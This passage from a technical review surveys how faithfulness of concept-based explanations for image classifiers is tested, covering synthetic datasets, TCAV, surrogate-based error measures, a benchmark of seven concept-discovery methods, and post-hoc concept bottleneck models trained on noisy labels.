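With artificial images, researchers can write the rule that determines each class. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) used images with up to 15 shapes, only five of which affected the class, and tested whether its method could find those five. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) used 16 visual patterns and three classes with two rules each. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) developed benchmarks in which researchers can vary the concepts and the quality of the labels to tell whether a failure comes from the model or the data.

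But the network may learn a different rule from the one that defines the labels. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) created Elements, a dataset of images with several objects that vary in colour, shape and texture. One class was "striped triangles". In the original version, all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally common, and only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers. In another version, the only red objects were triangles, and "red" also had a high score.

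Nicolson and colleagues call the TCAV score for "red" misleading. They think it unlikely that the network used the colour, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. But that accuracy only shows that the network didn't need red, since triangles could have other colours too. The network could still have used red as extra evidence for a triangle without making mistakes, because every red object in that dataset was a triangle. Testing the network on red striped squares would help to settle the question. If their colour raises the network's score for "striped triangles", the network does use red, as TCAV indicated.

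TCAV results on Elements also contradicted each other across layers. For the class "solid red squares", crosses appeared to raise the class score in one layer and lower it in another, although probes could recognise shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer. Nicolson and colleagues therefore recommend testing several layers.

*FunnyBirds* (2023) contains 50,500 images of 50 artificial bird species. Researchers can remove a part such as the beak and measure how the network's output changes. This estimates how important the part is to the network itself, so they don't have to rely on the labelling rule alone. Datasets made by pasting objects into photographs of scenes look more realistic, but Nicolson and colleagues point out that with them it is harder to know how each concept relates to the class.

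### Predicting the network's scores from the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja define faithfulness by how well an explanation reproduces the network's outputs. They studied methods that discover concepts without labels. For each class $i$, these methods produce a set of concept vectors and an importance $\alpha_{i,k}$ for each. If $c_{i,k}(x)$ is the strength of concept $k$ in image $x$, Kumar and Ahuja estimate the class score as

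$$\hat y_i(x)=\sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\,c_{i,k}(x).$$

They call this simple model a surrogate, and add the network's own constant term for each class. The surrogate needs no training, and they chose it to meet three requirements. It should be simple enough to represent what a person would do with the explanation, it should use every part of the explanation, and the evaluation should cover all the classes. A complicated surrogate could compensate for a poor explanation.

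They compare the surrogate with the network in two ways. If there are $n$ images and $C$ classes, and $p$ and $\hat p$ are the probabilities calculated from the scores $y$ and $\hat y$, the errors are

$$E_{\text{score}}=\frac1{nC}\sum_x\sum_i|y_i-\hat y_i|,\qquad E_{\text{prob}}=\frac1{2n}\sum_x\sum_i|p_i-\hat p_i|.$$

The probability error runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much probability would have to move between classes to match the network. It is easy to interpret, but it depends mostly on the most likely classes. The score error counts every class equally, but its scale differs between networks.

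The constructed bedroom classifier shows how this works. Its score is 4 × lamp + 3 × curtain − 5. A correct explanation has one concept vector, (0, 0.8, 0.6), with an importance of 5. A wrong explanation might use only the bed unit, with an importance of 7:

| Photograph | Network's score | Correct explanation | Bed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom, whole room in view | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bedroom, bed out of frame | 2 | 2 | −5 |
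| Warehouse full of beds | −5 | −5 | 2 |
| Kitchen | −5 | −5 | −5 |

If the score for "other" is fixed at 0, the bed explanation has a probability error of 0.44 on these four photographs. But if cropped bedrooms and bed warehouses made up only 1% of a collection, the error would be about 0.009. A low error therefore shows that an explanation predicts the network's outputs on the images tested, not that the network computes them in the same way.

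### The case against deletion tests

Many researchers test an explanation by deleting the concepts it ranks as most important and measuring how much the network's performance falls. Kumar and Ahuja reject these tests for two reasons. First, nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly, since setting something to zero may leave part of the concept in place or damage other concepts. Second, deletion can produce images or activations unlike any the network normally processes, and the network may respond to them erratically. Someone can also alter a network's behaviour on such inputs to hide what it relies on. Kumar and Ahuja base this argument on earlier research into pixel explanations and do not include a deletion test in their experiments.

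Permutation partly avoids the first problem because it uses real values instead of an arbitrary constant, but other units may still carry the concept. Kumar and Ahuja say that it is more accurate to remove a feature by averaging over its possible values, and repeated shuffling is a simple way to do this.

The second problem still applies, because shuffling breaks the correlations between units. As with a linear probe, this matters least in the final layer, which Kumar and Ahuja study, because each class score there is a weighted sum of the activations. Their objection is much stronger in earlier layers, but their measure doesn't work there.

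A surrogate cannot replace permutation because surrogates and interventions detect different errors. Shuffling the bed unit inside the network would show that the bed explanation is unfaithful, even in a collection where its surrogate error is low.

### Randomising the explanation

To test their measure, Kumar and Ahuja used a ResNet-50 that they had trained further to recognise the 101 kinds of object in the Caltech-101 dataset. The weights of its final layer provided an explanation they knew to be perfectly faithful. For each class, they used the direction of the weight vector as the concept and the vector's length as the importance. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and later made the concept vectors random too. A sound measure should give no error for the correct explanation and larger errors as more of it becomes random.

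They compared their measure with two earlier ones. The measure from ICE, a method for discovering concepts, rebuilds the layer's activations from the concepts and passes them to the network's own final layer. The measure from ConceptSHAP, the method introduced in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, does the same but trains a small neural network to rebuild the activations. These are the averages over ten runs:

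| Measure | Explanation | Same top class as the network | Probability error | Score error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | Correct | 100% | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| ICE | Random importances | 100% | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| ICE | All random | 3.3% | 0.882 | 3.17 |
| ConceptSHAP | Correct | 9.0% | 0.865 | 1.97 |
| ConceptSHAP | Random importances | 9.0% | 0.865 | 1.97 |
| ConceptSHAP | All random | 97.6% | 0.125 | 168.2 |
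| Kumar and Ahuja | Correct | 100% | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| Kumar and Ahuja | Random importances | 97.5% | 0.862 | 2.70 |
| Kumar and Ahuja | All random | 1.3% | 0.883 | 3.17 |

ICE's measure doesn't use the importances, so it gives a perfect result even when they are random. ConceptSHAP's measure doesn't use them either. When the whole explanation is random, two of its results improve greatly, but its score error becomes very large. Someone who checked only the top class would conclude that the random explanation was much better than the correct one.

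ConceptSHAP's result may be due more to training than to the measure's design. Its small neural network could in principle reproduce the correct scores exactly, but it matched only 9.0% of the top classes, which suggests that it trained badly. When Kumar and Ahuja trained it with a different loss, it matched about 6% of them whether the explanation was correct or random. Either way, a measure that relies on a trained surrogate can give a good explanation a low score.

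Kumar and Ahuja's own measure passes the test, but an error of zero was guaranteed because the correct explanation is the network's final layer and their surrogate has the same form as that layer. With random importances, the surrogate still chose the right class for 97.5% of images, yet its probability error was almost as high as for a completely random explanation. This is probably because the random importances, all between 0 and 1, made the scores too small and spread the probabilities almost evenly over the classes. The probability error can therefore be high even when the concepts are right, if the importances are on the wrong scale.

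### A benchmark of seven methods

Kumar and Ahuja then measured the faithfulness of seven methods, allowing each five concepts per class. They repeated the test on two other networks, except for HU-MCD, which requires changes to the network:

| Method | Same top class, ResNet-50 | Probability error, ResNet-50 | Probability error, VGG11 | Probability error, InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 0.936 | 0.847 |
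| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 0.884 | 0.754 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 0.844 | 0.652 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 0.616 | 0.595 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 0.738 | 0.327 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | – | – |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 | 0.567 | 0.226 |

The sparse autoencoder had the lowest probability error on all three networks, but its error of 0.195 on ResNet-50 means that about a fifth of the probability would have to move between classes to match the network's output. On VGG11, more than half would have to move. In another test on a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, the sparse autoencoder's estimates differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful.

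This conclusion depends on treating the importances as weights in a sum, which some methods were not designed for. ICE uses TCAV scores as its importances, and these are fractions between 0 and 1. For MCD and HU-MCD, which represent each concept by several directions, Kumar and Ahuja calculated the importances from the network's final weights, so the importances were already on the right scale. Part of the gap between ICE and MCD may therefore come from the scale of the importances. Kumar and Ahuja could reply that an importance score is of little use if nobody can work out the network's output from it.

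They suggest another cause for the large errors. Most methods learn each class's concepts only from images of that class, but the surrogate has to estimate the scores of all 101 classes for every image. The concepts for "piano", for example, may behave unpredictably on a photograph of a crab. The sparse autoencoder avoids this problem because it learned one set of 505 features from all the classes. Adding more concepts didn't reliably help. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, and their gains soon levelled off.

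The benchmark covers only the final layer, because a weighted sum can't represent the steps that follow an earlier layer. Even a perfect result wouldn't explain how the network computed that layer's activations or show whether people can understand the concepts. In the randomisation test, the correct explanation had no error, but it consisted of 101 lists of weights with no nameable concepts.

### Concept bottlenecks and wrong labels

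A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, such as "red" and "striped", and then uses only these predictions to choose a class. A post-hoc version adds concept predictions and a new final classifier to a trained, frozen network. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) tested whether these concept predictions are faithful, meaning that they match the true concept labels. This definition does not cover whether the original network uses those concepts.

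High classification accuracy doesn't show that a model relies on what its concepts are supposed to mean. Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the concept vectors with random directions and trained only the final classifier. As they added more directions, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, approached that of a network with no bottleneck. Models with real concepts did only slightly better than models with the same number of random directions. If a layer's activations vary in only 50 independent directions, 50 random measurements are generally enough to recover the activations, just as 50 equations can determine 50 unknowns. The final classifier can then use that information regardless of the concepts' supposed meanings.

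Permutation importance wouldn't reveal the problem. Shuffling one of the random measurements could raise the classification loss considerably, and if a researcher had named that measurement "bed", the increase would look like evidence that the model relied on beds.

Because few datasets have concept labels, researchers often get them from a vision-language model, which makes mistakes. Schmalwasser and colleagues worked out when these mistakes matter for a linear probe. If $\tilde c(x)$ is the label the probe trains on, $c(x)$ is the true label and $a_j(x)$ is the activation of unit $j$, the mistakes do no harm if

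$$E\big[(\tilde c(x)-c(x))\,a_j(x)\big]=0\quad\text{for every unit } j.$$

Wrong labels mislead the probe only if the network's activations help predict which labels are wrong. Suppose a vision-language model labels every photograph of water as showing a boat. The network has units that respond to water, so the probe learns to use them to predict "boat". If the mistakes are unrelated to anything in the images, the probe has no such pattern to learn.

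Randomly flipped labels don't strictly meet this condition. A flip can only add a label where the concept is absent or remove one where it is present, so the errors are related to the concept. But if a quarter of the labels are wrong, an ideal probe predicts a probability of 75% when the concept is present and 25% when it is absent. These probabilities are too close to 50%, but the probe's yes-or-no answers are still right.

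Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on images from Elements with a single object, where they knew every concept. The task was to sort the images into 36 classes. They compared the trained final classifier with a fixed one that applied the correct rule for turning concepts into classes:

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Trained classifier | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
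| True labels, 25% randomly flipped | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels on images that look very different | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier was almost perfect in every case, even when the concept predictions were badly wrong. With labels from Grounding DINO, the fixed rule did barely better than guessing, which would be right 3% of the time. Concept accuracy was also misleading because most concepts are absent from any one image, so a probe can be right 85% of the time while missing many of the concepts that are present. Schmalwasser and colleagues observed that Grounding DINO often failed to detect the concepts, probably because it was trained on natural photographs instead of geometric shapes.

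One proposed way to choose between sources of labels is to measure the correlation between their mistakes and the network's activations. On this dataset, the average correlation was lowest for Grounding DINO (0.142), followed by CLIP (0.152) and DINOv3 (0.155). Grounding DINO would therefore be chosen, even though it did worst under the fixed rule. The differences are small, and an average correlation doesn't account for the number of mistakes. Computing it also requires true labels for at least a sample of images.

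The 21% result has a different cause. Those labels were correct, but the probe was trained on abstract patterns and then had to recognise the same concepts in images of objects. Schmalwasser and colleagues detected this problem without concept labels for the new images by training a simple classifier on the network's activations to tell the two image sets apart. The more easily the classifier separated the sets, the worse the concept probes did on the new images, with a correlation above 0.9 on Elements and above 0.85 when they compared photographs of birds with images from Broden.
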